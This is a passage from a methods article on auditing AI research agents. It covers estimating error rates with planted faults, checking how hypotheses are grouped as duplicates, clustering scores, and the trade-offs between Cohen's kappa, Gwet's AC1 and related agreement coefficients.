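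Published validations often fall short of this. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to sort more than 11,000 research ideas by motivation and method. The model agreed closely with two human annotators from the research team (average Cohen's kappa of 0.84 for motivation and 0.81 for method). But the team checked agreement on the same 150 papers it had used to develop the categories, and two annotators are too few for either test. The annotators also seem to have judged labels the model had already assigned, which tends to raise agreement.

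### Why three agreeing models are not three experts

Suppose each of three annotators misses 40 percent of faults. If their misses are independent, all three will miss 6.4 percent of faults (0.4³). If they find the same faults difficult, all three could miss up to 40 percent. Human experts share some blind spots, especially if they trained together. Language models probably share more, because they learn from much the same text and often copy the same standard solution.

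Ran and colleagues found two problems on which many answers shared the same error. They collected 48 answers to each problem by running 16 model configurations three times. On one problem, 27 of the 48 answers gave the same wrong value, so a majority vote would have made that value the official answer. On the other, 21 answers left out the same factor.

Repeated readings by one model are even less independent. Dong's auditor caught 10.7 percent of the defective general-purpose functions in a single reading. Eight independent readings at that rate would catch 60 percent (1 − 0.893⁸), but the auditor's eight readings caught only 30 percent. Dong also combined 20 readings by three models, which together missed 57 of the 110 defective programs.

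Agreement between models can also hide a difference in quality. Baumgärtner and Gurevych used GPT-OSS 20B to decide whether a reported mismatch was the same as one on their list, and also tried Qwen3 32B. The two models agreed well, with a kappa of 0.84, but against human labels GPT-OSS had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 87.5 percent and Qwen3 only 70.0 percent.

For now, a model is probably most useful as an extra reader whose flags people check. Dude's reports and those of Gemini 2.5 Pro were nearly always valid, and Dong's auditor found defects that the researcher had missed. But to estimate an error rate, people still need to read the programs that the model doesn't flag.

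### Planting errors in a human annotation batch

The same method works for human annotators. Someone who will not annotate takes agent-written programs that a careful reader has confirmed as faithful and changes a few lines in some of them. In the savings study, this person might delete income from the regression, rerun the program and update the numbers in the analysis, but leave the sentence saying the result is adjusted for income. If the numbers were not updated, annotators could find the error without reading the code.

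The planted faults should resemble those auditors are likely to encounter, including steps that are not in the plan. If the agent has its own reviewer, as AutoDiscovery does, it should check the altered programs first, and only those that pass should enter the batch. Unaltered programs serve as controls, but no annotator should see both versions of a program. Annotators can know that the batch contains planted faults, but not how many, and they should name the fault whenever they flag a program.

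Solving the earlier equation for the true error rate gives

p = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate).

Epidemiologists use this correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

Suppose a batch contains 300 ordinary programs, 50 with planted faults and 100 sound controls. The annotators flag 18 of the ordinary programs (6 percent), 25 of the planted faults (50 percent) and 2 of the controls (2 percent). The estimated error rate is

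p = (0.06 − 0.02) / (0.50 − 0.02) = 8.3 percent.

About 25 of the 300 programs are faulty, although the annotators flagged only 18 and some of those flags were false alarms. The 95 percent interval for the share of faulty programs runs from about 0 to 16 percent. Much of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which was estimated from two flags.

The correction is almost useless when faults are rare and the false-alarm rate is high. In a single reading of the scientific code, Dong's auditor flagged 61.7 percent of defective programs and 19.8 percent of correct ones. If it flagged 22 percent of a new batch, the formula would estimate that 5 percent of the programs were defective. But the interval around the false-alarm rate runs from 12.9 to 27.2 percent, and varying that rate alone across the interval would move the estimate from 19 percent to below zero.

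Someone should therefore check the code behind every flag. If 12 of the 18 flagged programs turn out to be faulty, the other 6 are false alarms and are dropped, so the estimate is (12/300) / 0.50 = 8 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 13 percent. With this method, a planted fault should count as caught only if the annotator named it.

The corrected rate may still be too low, because planted faults can be easier to find than natural ones. In another of Dong's studies, the auditor flagged 90 of 92 programs with planted defects but only 33 of 110 with natural ones. The two sets came from different problems, which may explain part of the gap. If the human annotators in the example caught 30 percent of natural faults, the 12 confirmed faults would imply an error rate of 13 percent.

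## Whether hypotheses grouped as duplicates are duplicates

Annotators can judge a plan or a piece of code on its own, but they have to compare hypotheses in pairs to identify duplicates. A run of 500 hypotheses contains 500 × 499 / 2 = 124,750 pairs, which is too many for people to read, so a program groups the hypotheses into clusters and people check a sample of its decisions. Pairwise precision is the share of pairs within clusters that are true duplicates. Pairwise recall is the share of all true duplicate pairs that the program placed in the same cluster.

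### A cut-off on similarity

The cheapest method uses an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers (a vector) so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v is

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|),

which equals 1 when they point the same way. The researcher chooses a cut-off and treats every pair above it as duplicates.

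In their 2024 study, Si and colleagues had an agent write 4,000 short ideas on each of seven topics. They discarded any idea whose similarity score with an earlier idea on the same topic was above 0.8, a cut-off they chose after inspecting pairs by hand. Only about 200 of the 4,000 remained, even though the researchers had shown the model the titles of its earlier ideas to prevent repetition. Later batches added fewer and fewer non-duplicates, until the total levelled off.

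The obvious explanation is that the model ran out of ideas. But the test also gets harder to pass as the list grows, because the last idea has 3,999 chances to resemble an earlier one. Suppose all 4,000 ideas were different, and any two had a 1 in 200 chance of scoring above 0.8 anyway. If those chances were independent, the expected number of survivors would be

1 + 0.995 + 0.995² + … + 0.995³⁹⁹⁹ = 200.

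The real list probably did contain a great many repeats, but a count of 200 is hard to interpret without knowing how often the cut-off discards distinct ideas.

A cut-off of 0.8 also means different things for different embedding models. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched a language model's training data for passages that pose the same problem as a benchmark question in different words. Among the candidate pairs that scored above 0.8 on their embedding model, 60 to 85 percent were duplicates. With the same cut-off, a model built for program code caught 0.20 percent of the duplicates they had already found for a set of simple programming problems.

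Jansen and colleagues instead relied on an expert, who picked 50 CodeScientist ideas that looked "sufficiently different from one another". This is a sensible way to choose experiments, but it doesn't estimate how many of the agent's ideas repeat each other.

### How AutoDiscovery merges hypotheses

Agarwal and colleagues combine embeddings with a language model. The procedure runs once, after the search has used up its budget:

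1. Every hypothesis starts as its own cluster. A standard clustering program joins the two closest clusters, then the next two, until only one is left. The sequence of joins forms a tree.
2. At each join, the procedure takes one representative hypothesis from each side and shows both to GPT-4o, with their contexts, variables and relationships listed separately.
3. GPT-4o answers repeatedly whether the two are equivalent. If more than 0.7 of the answers are "true", the clusters merge. Otherwise they stay apart.
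4. The procedure continues until GPT-4o has reviewed every remaining join or the only joins left involve branches that it has already rejected.

A tree of 500 hypotheses has 499 joins, so GPT-4o checks at most 0.4 percent of the pairs. This saving reduces recall. Suppose the tree first joins "people who spent down their savings are heavier" with "people who spent down their savings are lighter", because the sentences differ by one word. GPT-4o correctly rejects the match. A reworded version of the first claim joins the same branch one level up, but that branch already contains a rejection. If the stopping rule works as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, GPT-4o never compares the two true duplicates.

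The 0.7 threshold may also matter less than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues do not report how many answers they sample, and they list a temperature of zero (almost no randomness) for most of the agent's roles. If they used it here too, the repeated answers would nearly always be identical.

### The definition decides the count

GPT-4o's instructions required the context, variables and relationship to match, but the annotators could also accept pairs with nearly the same meaning. (The paper's main text instead says the annotators were asked whether the two hypotheses were "structurally equivalent".) Several pairs from the savings survey get different answers under GPT-4o's instructions and the annotators'. The original hypothesis is that, with income held constant, people who spent down their savings have a higher body mass index.

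| Second hypothesis | Do context, variables and relationship match? | Near-duplicate in meaning? |
|---|---|---|
| The same claim in other words | Yes | Yes |
| The same claim about women only | No, the context differs | Arguable |
| The same people have a lower body mass index | No, the relationship differs | Probably not |
| The same people are more likely to be obese | No, the outcome differs | Probably |
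| Impatient people have a higher body mass index | No, impatience is a different concept | Arguable |

Including the original, there are six hypotheses. Under GPT-4o's rule, there are five distinct claims. An annotator who accepts every pair as duplicates except the one with the opposite direction counts two. The rule in *Searching for What Matters* ignores direction, so that pair would also count as duplicates.

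The last row is a problem for both rules. If the agent uses the saving column as its measure of impatience, the two hypotheses lead to the same regression and the same b₁, yet they count as two discoveries under GPT-4o's rule. An auditor who mainly wants to avoid counting one regression twice could ask whether a single analysis would answer both hypotheses. Under that test, the impatience claim and the opposite-direction claim are grouped with the original, while the claims about women and obesity stay separate.

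Asking the annotators a looser question probably raised the measured precision. If GPT-4o merged the claim about women with the general claim, it broke its instructions, but an annotator looking for near-duplicates could still accept the pair. The looser question would also lower recall, because the procedure is not meant to group most near-duplicates.

Agarwal and colleagues seem to use both ideas of sameness. They note that many findings from their search program without a language model repeat one relationship across different subgroups and "essentially encode the same generalized insight". But under the instructions to GPT-4o, hypotheses about different subgroups count as different.

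The number of duplicates can depend heavily on whether the definition requires the same problem or the same approach. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare papers from 2026 with the five most similar papers from the same field and year. In machine learning systems, 28 percent of papers shared their problem with at least one of the five, and 4 percent shared their approach.

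An audit should give annotators a written rule for each kind of borderline pair. It also helps to let them mark a pair as the same claim, overlapping claims or different claims. The audit can then report the number of distinct hypotheses both with the overlapping pairs merged and with them kept apart. Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter's 1969 theory of record linkage, the task of finding database entries that refer to the same person or company, has a similar middle category. It classifies pairs as links, non-links or possible links, and a clerk reviews the possible links.

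### What 120 pairs from inside the clusters measure

AutoDiscovery's 120 pairs all came from within clusters, so the 90.76 percent estimates pairwise precision, not recall. A program that merged only word-for-word copies would have 100 percent precision but could miss nearly every duplicate in the run. If the 90.76 percent means 108 duplicates among 119 pairs, and the pairs are independent, the 95 percent interval runs from 84 to 95 percent. The real uncertainty is probably larger, since several pairs may come from one cluster and share a mistake.

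The design may also have encouraged annotators to answer "Duplicate". They were authors, so they may have known that every pair came from a cluster, and always answering "Duplicate" would have been right about nine times in ten. Mixing in pairs from different clusters, without marking them, would show whether the annotators were distinguishing duplicates from non-duplicates. These control pairs should be similar enough to be mistaken for duplicates, such as a claim that a group of people is heavier and a claim that the same group is lighter.

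Drawing pairs at random from the whole run is a poor way to measure recall. If 1,000 of the 124,750 pairs are duplicates, a random sample of 120 pairs will contain 0.96 duplicates on average and has a 38 percent chance of containing none.

### Estimating recall by similarity band

Auditors can instead sample more heavily where duplicates are likely and correct for it afterwards. Spiesberger and colleagues found that the share of duplicates rose steeply with cosine similarity, from near zero at the low end of their candidates, so similarity is a good basis for dividing up the pairs. Suppose an agent has put 900 pairs of hypotheses into shared clusters, and the auditor splits the others into three bands:

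| Pairs | Number | Labelled | Duplicates among those labelled | Estimated duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same cluster | 900 | 100 | 91 | 819 |
| Different clusters, similarity above 0.8 | 1,850 | 100 | 20 | 370 |
| Different clusters, 0.6 to 0.8 | 12,000 | 200 | 2 | 120 |
| Different clusters, below 0.6 | 110,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |

Each estimate is the share of duplicates among the labelled pairs multiplied by the number of pairs in the row. Precision is 91 percent, and

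recall = 819 / (819 + 370 + 120) = 63 percent.

Without the weights, recall would appear to be 91 / (91 + 20 + 2) = 81 percent. That is too high because each labelled pair in the first row stands for nine pairs, while each in the third row stands for 60.

The recall estimate is uncertain because of the bands where few duplicates were found. Two duplicates in 200 pairs are compatible with a true rate from 0.12 to 3.6 percent, and that range alone moves recall from 68 to 51 percent. The uncertainty is greater in the bottom band, where finding no duplicates in 100 pairs still allows a rate of about 3 percent, or 3,300 duplicates, which would lower recall to 18 percent.

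More labels would help, but annotators would have to label about 3,300 pairs, and find no duplicates, to show that the bottom band holds fewer than 100. A better approach is to rule out most of the band in advance. Record-linkage researchers do this with blocking, comparing only records that share some feature, such as a year of birth. If duplicates must have the same variables, a program can discard every pair in which one hypothesis concerns body mass index and the other does not. Someone has to standardise the names first, or the program will treat "BMI" and "body mass index" as different variables and discard real duplicates.

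The auditor also has to look beyond the nearest neighbour. For competitive programming problems, Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate in 28 percent of cases when they checked only the single closest match, and in 76 percent when they checked the 100 closest matches in each of five training datasets.

If a language model labels all the pairs, even a small error rate produces many wrong labels. Spiesberger and colleagues checked their judge, Gemini 3 Flash, against 190 items they had labelled by hand. It identified at least 96 percent of the exact or equivalent pairs and wrongly labelled at most 5.5 percent of the non-duplicates as duplicates. At that rate, the bottom band alone would produce up to 6,050 false duplicates, several times the number of real ones in the whole run. The judge also missed 17 to 30 percent of the pairs in which one task was a subset of the other, much as the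 version of the savings claim for women is a subset of the general claim. A model is more useful for proposing candidates for people to check.

### Chains and large clusters

Two hypotheses can each be a near-duplicate of a third without being near-duplicates of each other. For example, three versions of the savings claim might cover all adults (A), adults under 65 (B) and adults under 50 (C). An annotator might accept A and B as near-duplicates, and also B and C, but reject A and C. Clusters cannot represent these judgments, because grouping all three treats A and C as duplicates, and splitting them separates at least one accepted pair. AutoDiscovery is likely to produce such chains because it builds each new hypothesis on earlier ones in the same branch.

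The outcome then depends on details unrelated to the claims. Once A and B have merged, AutoDiscovery compares C with a single representative of the cluster. If that is B, C joins the cluster, and one of the three pairs, A and C, is wrong. If it is A, C stays out. The filter that Si and colleagues used depends on the order in which the ideas arrive. In the order A, B, C, it keeps only A, because it rejects C for resembling B even though it has already discarded B. In the order A, C, B, it keeps both A and C. Requiring a new hypothesis to match every member of a cluster prevents chains but takes more comparisons.

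Long chains matter because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of a cluster's size. A cluster of two contains one pair, and a cluster of 20 contains 190. Suppose an agent correctly forms 50 clusters of two but also joins two groups of ten into one cluster of 20. Of the 190 pairs in the large cluster, 90 are duplicates, so

precision = (50 + 90) / (50 + 190) = 58 percent,

although 50 of the 51 clusters are perfect. An auditor who picks a cluster at random and then a pair within it would get about 99 percent. Both figures are correct, but they answer different questions. Agarwal and colleagues do not specify how they drew their pairs from the clusters, so the 90.76 percent could be either kind of average.

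### Scores for a whole clustering

When annotators have worked out the true groups for a set of hypotheses, they can summarise a program's performance in one number. Consider six hypotheses about the survey:

- A, B and C state the savings claim in different words.
- D and E both state that older people are heavier at any given income.
- F states that men earn more than women.

The true groups are {A, B, C}, {D, E} and {F}. The program returns {A, B}, {C, D, E} and {F}, perhaps because C and D both contain the phrase "tend to be heavier".

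Pairwise F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The program grouped four pairs (AB, CD, CE and DE), and there are four true pairs (AB, AC, BC and DE). AB and DE appear in both lists, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.50.

B-cubed, which Amit Bagga and Breck Baldwin introduced in 1998, gives each hypothesis equal weight. For each one, the auditor counts how many members of its cluster belong to its true group, including the hypothesis itself. Dividing by the size of the cluster gives its precision, and dividing by the size of the true group gives its recall. The averages over A to F are

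precision = (1 + 1 + 1/3 + 2/3 + 2/3 + 1) / 6 = 0.78

recall = (2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 6 = 0.78,

and the F1 formula again gives 0.78.

The adjusted Rand index, which Lawrence Hubert and Phipps Arabie published in 1985, subtracts the overlap expected if hypotheses fell at random into clusters of the same sizes:

expected = program's pairs × true pairs / all pairs = 4 × 4 / 15 = 1.07

index = (shared pairs − expected) / (average of program's and true pairs − expected) = (2 − 1.07) / (4 − 1.07) = 0.32.

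One clustering thus scores 0.50, 0.78 or 0.32, so figures from different studies are comparable only if they use the same measure.

Pairwise F1 suits an audit that samples pairs, because weighted samples can estimate both precision and recall. Large clusters dominate the score, and hypotheses without duplicates affect it only if the program wrongly merges them. B-cubed suits a reader who looks up one hypothesis and wants to know how far to trust its cluster, but it is too generous when duplicates are rare. If 500 hypotheses contain 25 duplicate pairs and the program merges nothing, the B-cubed score is still 0.97, while pairwise recall and the adjusted Rand index are both zero. The adjusted Rand index is best for comparing two complete groupings, such as when two annotators have each sorted the same 60 hypotheses.

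An auditor can estimate B-cubed without knowing the true groups for the whole run by drawing 30 hypotheses at random and, for each one, searching the other 499 for all its duplicates. The search is slow, but it measures recall directly.

### What the errors do to the number of discoveries

A false merge lowers the number of distinct hypotheses, and a missed duplicate raises it. In the six-hypothesis example the two errors cancel, so the program returns three clusters, matching the three true groups, even though it puts C in the wrong one.

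Wrong merges and missed duplicates are unlikely to cancel out when precision is much higher than recall. Suppose an agent tests 500 hypotheses, among which duplicates occur only in pairs. It merges 60 separate pairs and reports 440 distinct hypotheses. If 55 of the merges are right and these are 60 percent of the true duplicate pairs, there are about 92 such pairs, and the correct count is about 408. The agent has overstated its output by 8 percent, despite a precision of 92 percent.

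This relationship does not hold for large clusters. The cluster of 20 that combined two groups of ten contains 100 false pairs but lowers the count by only one, from 52 to 51. An audit meant to correct the number of discoveries should therefore estimate how many clusters need splitting or joining, as well as the share of wrong pairs.

Errors of this size could affect comparisons between systems. Agarwal and colleagues report that AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29 percent more surprising hypotheses than other search methods, after removing duplicates. If the procedure missed the same share of duplicates for every method, the ranking would probably hold. But the share missed may depend on how a method or model phrases its hypotheses. When o4-mini replaced GPT-4o, AutoDiscovery's advantage over a simpler tree search disappeared, and Agarwal and colleagues suspect that reasoning models propose fewer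 duplicates. However, o4-mini's hypotheses are also more complex, and the rule requires every variable and condition to match, so each extra detail makes a pair less likely to count as duplicates and could make the hypotheses seem more original than they are.

Before merging duplicates, an auditor should compare their results. Two experiments that test the same claim on the same data should normally reach the same conclusion. If one finds that people who spent down their savings are heavier and the other finds no difference, one of the programs may have left out income.

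### Evidence that machine-written ideas are narrow

Zhong and colleagues also checked their comparison's judgements of sameness with people, which few studies of narrowness have done. Six language models wrote more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Luna, compared each proposal with similar ones from the same population on five points, including the problem, the approach and the research plan. The diversity score is the share of these points that none of the similar proposals match, with more weight for points that rarely match.

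Papers published in 2026 scored 84 to 88 percent. The models scored 10 to 85 percent, and none reached the human level in its area. The scores depended heavily on the instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 13 percent when it wrote about automated research without an assigned topic, and 63 percent when it had assigned topics and access to earlier proposals.

To test the judge, Zhong and colleagues gave 40 pairs to three annotators with training ranging from a master's programme to a PhD in computer science. The judge had found whole-idea matches in fewer than one in 1,000 of its comparisons between proposals and papers, so almost every pair in a random sample would have been easy to reject. The researchers therefore chose pairs so that the judge had found the same problem in half and the same motivation in half. The judge agreed with the majority of annotators on 87.5 percent of pairs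 for the problem, 87.5 percent for the approach, 72.5 percent for the research plan and 70 percent for the motivation.

Those percentages apply to the selected pairs and would need to be weighted to describe ordinary ones. For the approach, the judge marked 19 of the 40 pairs as matches and disagreed with the majority on five of the 40. If all five were false matches, its precision in the sample was 14 out of 19, or 74 percent. If all five were misses, its precision was perfect, but 5 of the 21 pairs it rejected were real matches. Rejected pairs are far more common outside the sample, so even a much lower miss rate there could mean that the judge misses most shared approaches, in which case the models' proposals would be even more repetitive than the scores indicate.

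Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, studied 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five models. They measured breadth as the average cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between ideas in the same research area. The average was 0.554 for machine-written ideas and 0.599 for human papers, and the machine-written ideas were narrower in 11 of 12 scientific fields. They also had a language model compare each idea with the five papers that had prompted it. Only 10.5 percent of ideas posed a new research question, while 90.4 percent introduced a new method, so the share that counts as repetition again depends on the definition. They checked these labels with three other language models but not with people.

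The number of duplicates is hard to infer from a small difference in average distance. Suppose a set of 1,300 ideas contained only 13 distinct ones, each repeated 100 times, and the distinct ideas were as far apart on average as the human papers (0.599). Only 7.6 percent of the pairs would be copies, and the average distance would be 0.599 × 0.924 = 0.553. Tang and Yang measured almost exactly this average, but 1,300 different ideas that were all slightly closer together than the human papers would also produce it.

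## Agreement coefficients and the assumptions behind them

Whether annotators label plans, programs or pairs of hypotheses, an audit has to report how consistently they did so. Observed agreement is not enough, because two people who guess will also match some of the time. Most coefficients that correct for this have the form

coefficient = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

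The coefficient is 1 when annotators agree on everything and 0 when they agree only as often as they would by guessing. If two annotators agree on 95 percent of programs and would agree on 50 percent by guessing, the coefficient is (0.95 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.90. Nobody can observe how often annotators would agree by guessing, so each coefficient relies on an assumption about how they guess.

### Models of guessing

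*Implementing a general framework for assessing interrater agreement in Stata* (Klein, 2018) presents the common coefficients in a single notation. Suppose two annotators label items "yes" or "no". The first answers "yes" for a share a of the items, the second for a share b, and m is the average of a and b.

| Coefficient | Chance agreement | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) | Both guess on every item, each at their own rate of "yes" |
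| Scott's pi | m² + (1 − m)² | Both guess on every item, at one shared rate |
| Brennan and Prediger's coefficient | 1/2 | Both guess on every item, and the labels are equally likely |
| Gwet's AC1 | 2 × m × (1 − m) | They guess on some items only, and the labels are then equally likely |

For kappa, the chance term is the average share of programs on which the two annotators would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as that annotator's actual labels. Scott's pi uses the proportions in both annotators' combined labels instead. Brennan and Prediger's model treats all labels as equally likely, so chance agreement is 1/q for q labels. With two labels, this coefficient is the same as PABAK, the "prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa".

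In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) bases AC1 on the assumptions that annotators guess on an unknown part of the items and that chance agreement arises only when at least one of them guesses. A guess is like a fair coin toss, so it matches the other annotator's label half the time. Chance agreement is therefore half the probability that at least one annotator guesses.

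That probability is also unknown, so Gwet approximates it by 4 × m × (1 − m), which is 1 when the labels divide evenly and 0 when they are all the same. Half of this is the chance term in the table. Gwet reasons that frequent coin tosses would push the labels towards an even split, so a lopsided split suggests few guesses. But the labels may divide evenly because half of the programs really are faulty. The formula then implies constant guessing, even if both annotators are experts who never guess. With q labels, the chance term is the sum of share × (1 − share) over all labels, divided by q − 1.

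Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement.

The expected disagreement is the probability that two labels drawn at random from all the labels in the study differ. With two annotators, two labels and n items, it equals 2 × m × (1 − m) × 2n / (2n − 1). The last factor is a small-sample correction, without which alpha would equal Scott's pi. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures for language data, equates two-annotator alpha with Cohen's kappa. The two are only approximately equal and can differ noticeably when one annotator is much stricter than the other.

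### Two batches with 95 agreements

The choice of model hardly matters when both labels are common. Suppose two annotators label two batches of 100 programs, where "yes" means that the code is faithful to the plan:

| | Balanced batch | One-sided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say "yes" | 48 | 95 |
| Both say "no" | 47 | 0 |
| Only the first says "yes" | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second says "yes" | 3 | 3 |
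| Observed agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Scott's pi | 0.90 | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.90 | −0.02 |
| Brennan and Prediger | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

In the one-sided batch, the annotators say "yes" to 97 and 98 programs. The calculation for kappa is

chance agreement = 0.97 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.02 = 0.951

kappa = (0.950 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) = −0.02.

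For AC1, m is 0.975, so

chance agreement = 2 × 0.975 × 0.025 = 0.049

AC1 = (0.950 − 0.049) / (1 − 0.049) = 0.95.

In 1990, Alvan Feinstein and Domenic Cicchetti described the paradox that annotators can agree on nearly everything and still have a low kappa. If two annotators say "yes" so often that they would match on 95 percent of items by chance, five disagreements in 100 items are enough to bring kappa down to zero.

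A kappa near zero in a batch like this is better evidence about the sample than about the annotators. They answered "no" only five times in total, never for the same program, so the batch provides no evidence that they can recognise unfaithful code. It doesn't show that they are bad at it either, because all 100 programs may have been faithful.

Feinstein and Cicchetti also described a second paradox, in which kappa rises when the annotators' standards differ. Suppose two annotators both accept 60 programs, both reject 10 and disagree about 30. If each is stricter in 15 of the 30 disagreements, kappa is 0.20. If the same annotator is stricter in all 30, kappa is 0.29, because annotators with such different acceptance rates would agree less often by chance. Scott's pi is 0.20 in both cases. An audit should therefore report each annotator's rejection rate alongside kappa.

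### The case for AC1

Gwet attributes the first paradox to a defect in kappa's chance term, which treats every label as a possible guess. In one of Gwet's examples, two raters classify 125 people. They agree that 118 are positive and disagree about the other seven. Observed agreement is 94 percent and AC1 is 0.94, but Scott's pi is −0.03.

Gwet also ran a simulation in which 95 percent of the items belonged to one category. In one version, each of two raters guessed by tossing a fair coin on 5 percent of the items and labelled the rest correctly. Gwet excluded agreements that involved a guess and defined true reliability as the raters' agreement rate on the remaining items, which is 0.95 here. In samples of 20 to 100 items, AC1 was on average within 1 percent of that value, while kappa was 32 to 39 percent too low.

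The same model shows how the coefficients change when the raters stay the same but the material changes. Someone who guesses on 5 percent of items is right 97.5 percent of the time. For two such annotators in a very large batch, the formulas give:

| Share of programs that are faithful | Kappa | AC1 | Share of "unfaithful" labels that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 98% |
| 95% | 0.64 | 0.94 | 67% |
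| 98% | 0.42 | 0.95 | 44% |

AC1 hardly changes, so it suits a researcher who wants to describe how careful the annotators are in general. Kappa falls by more than half, although the annotators are no less careful. That fall is worth taking seriously because, as the last column shows, most of the annotators' flags are wrong when only 2 percent of programs are faulty. Occasional slips on the other 98 percent produce more flags than the real faults do.

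Studies of real ratings often favour AC1 because it stays close to observed agreement. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013) had pairs of clinicians diagnose personality disorders in 67 patients. Across disorders and pairs, kappa ranged from 0 to 1 and AC1 from 0.75 to 1. They recommend using AC1, or at least reporting it beside kappa. Gwet was a co-author. However, closeness to observed agreement is a poor argument for AC1, because its purpose is to correct that figure, and no correction would be needed if the uncorrected figure were the standard.

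A better test needs a task with known answers, so that researchers can estimate how many agreements were lucky guesses. In *Interrater reliability estimators tested against true interrater reliabilities*, Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2022) had more than 300 people judge bars of known length on a screen. They grouped the paired judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each, varying the number of categories, the difficulty and how unevenly the labels divided.

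| Measure | Variation in true reliability explained | Average error | Average value when 99% of items have one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed agreement | 84% | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| AC1 | 72% | 0.09 | 0.62 |
| Cohen's kappa | 31% | 0.32 | 0.04 |

True reliability in the most uneven sessions averaged 0.56, about the same as in the balanced ones. Scott's pi and Krippendorff's alpha did as badly as kappa. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people guess reluctantly, when a task is hard, and that a correction for chance agreement should depend on the task's difficulty rather than on the distribution of labels.

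Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about audits. Zhao and colleagues defined true reliability as observed agreement minus lucky agreement, without dividing by 1 − chance agreement, so their standard is close to observed agreement. They also assembled the sessions afterwards, so the participants presumably never worked through a batch in which 99 answers out of 100 were the same. Someone who has just approved 60 programs in a row may approve the next one without reading it closely, and the experiment would not have captured that habit.

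### Two annotators who do not look

Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, object to AC1's chance term, 2 × m × (1 − m). If two people label independently and each says "yes" at rate m, this is the probability that they disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with an expected rate of disagreement, which Vach and Gerke find counterintuitive. As one label becomes more dominant, chance agreement becomes more likely, but AC1's correction for it shrinks.

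Suppose two annotators never open the code and answer "yes" at random for 95 percent of programs. Out of 100 programs, they will on average agree on about 90 "yes" answers and almost no "no" answers. The expected values are

observed agreement = 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905

kappa = (0.905 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0

AC1 = (0.905 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.90.

An AC1 of 0.90 would look excellent in a paper, yet the labels contain no information about the programs. The same problem occurs at less extreme rates. *Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) reports a simulation in which annotators applied labels at random 80 percent of the time. Their average AC1 was 0.53, while a coefficient like Scott's pi stayed near zero.

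AC1 can be high even when agreement is as low as the annotators' acceptance rates allow. If two annotators each accept 90 of 100 programs, they can disagree about at most 20. Vach and Gerke calculate that with 20 disagreements, AC1 would be 0.76 and kappa −0.11.

Gwet's model assumes that people who guess choose each label half the time, so it doesn't cover these annotators. Gwet concedes that this assumption may not always hold. It is reasonable for a conscientious annotator who can't judge a particular program, but much less so for a tired one who approves anything that looks normal. In an audit where nearly all programs are faithful, inattentive annotators will usually behave like the tired one.

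Vach and Gerke also reject the claim that AC1 is less biased. Gwet's simulation measured each coefficient against a true value that comes from the same framework as AC1, so AC1 came closest, as expected. Vach and Gerke leave open whether AC1 could have a separate use. In an audit, AC1 is weak evidence that annotators read the material. It is most defensible as a description of overall consistency among annotators who are known to have read it.

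AC1 is easier to interpret when an audit also reports the value that random labelling at the same rates would produce. An AC1 of 0.95 means much less if that baseline is 0.90 than if it is zero.

### Agreement on the rare label

Part of the dispute disappears when an audit reports agreement separately for each label. For "no", the formula is

agreement on "no" = 2 × both "no" / (2 × both "no" + disagreements),

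and the formula for "yes" has the same form. Statisticians call these figures negative and positive specific agreement. Agreement on "no" is the probability that, if one annotator has rejected a program, the other has rejected it too.

In the balanced batch, agreement is 95 percent on each label. In the one-sided batch, it is 97 percent on "yes" and zero on "no". The two annotators who never opened the code would have 95 percent agreement on "yes" and 5 percent on "no", so a reader could detect the problem from the figure for "no".

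Specific agreement isn't corrected for chance, but the correction rarely matters when a label is rare. If two annotators guess at random and use a label equally often, their expected agreement on it is that label's share of all labels. Suppose two annotators both accept 92 programs, both reject 4 and disagree about 4, with each rejecting two that the other accepts. Agreement on "no" is 8 / 12 = 67 percent, and "no" makes up 6 percent of the labels. Correcting for chance gives (0.67 − 0.06) / (1 − 0.06) = 0.65, which is Scott's pi. Starting from agreement on "yes" gives the same number. When one label is rare, pi and kappa are therefore close to the agreement on that label, which is why they can be so low when observed agreement is high.

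An audit most needs agreement on the "no" labels, because they determine the error rate and which programs someone corrects or discards. If nearly all programs are faithful, high agreement on "faithful" is easy to reach and doesn't show whether two people would flag the same faults. For pairs of hypotheses, the rare label is "not a duplicate" when the pairs come from inside a cluster and "duplicate" when they come from different clusters.

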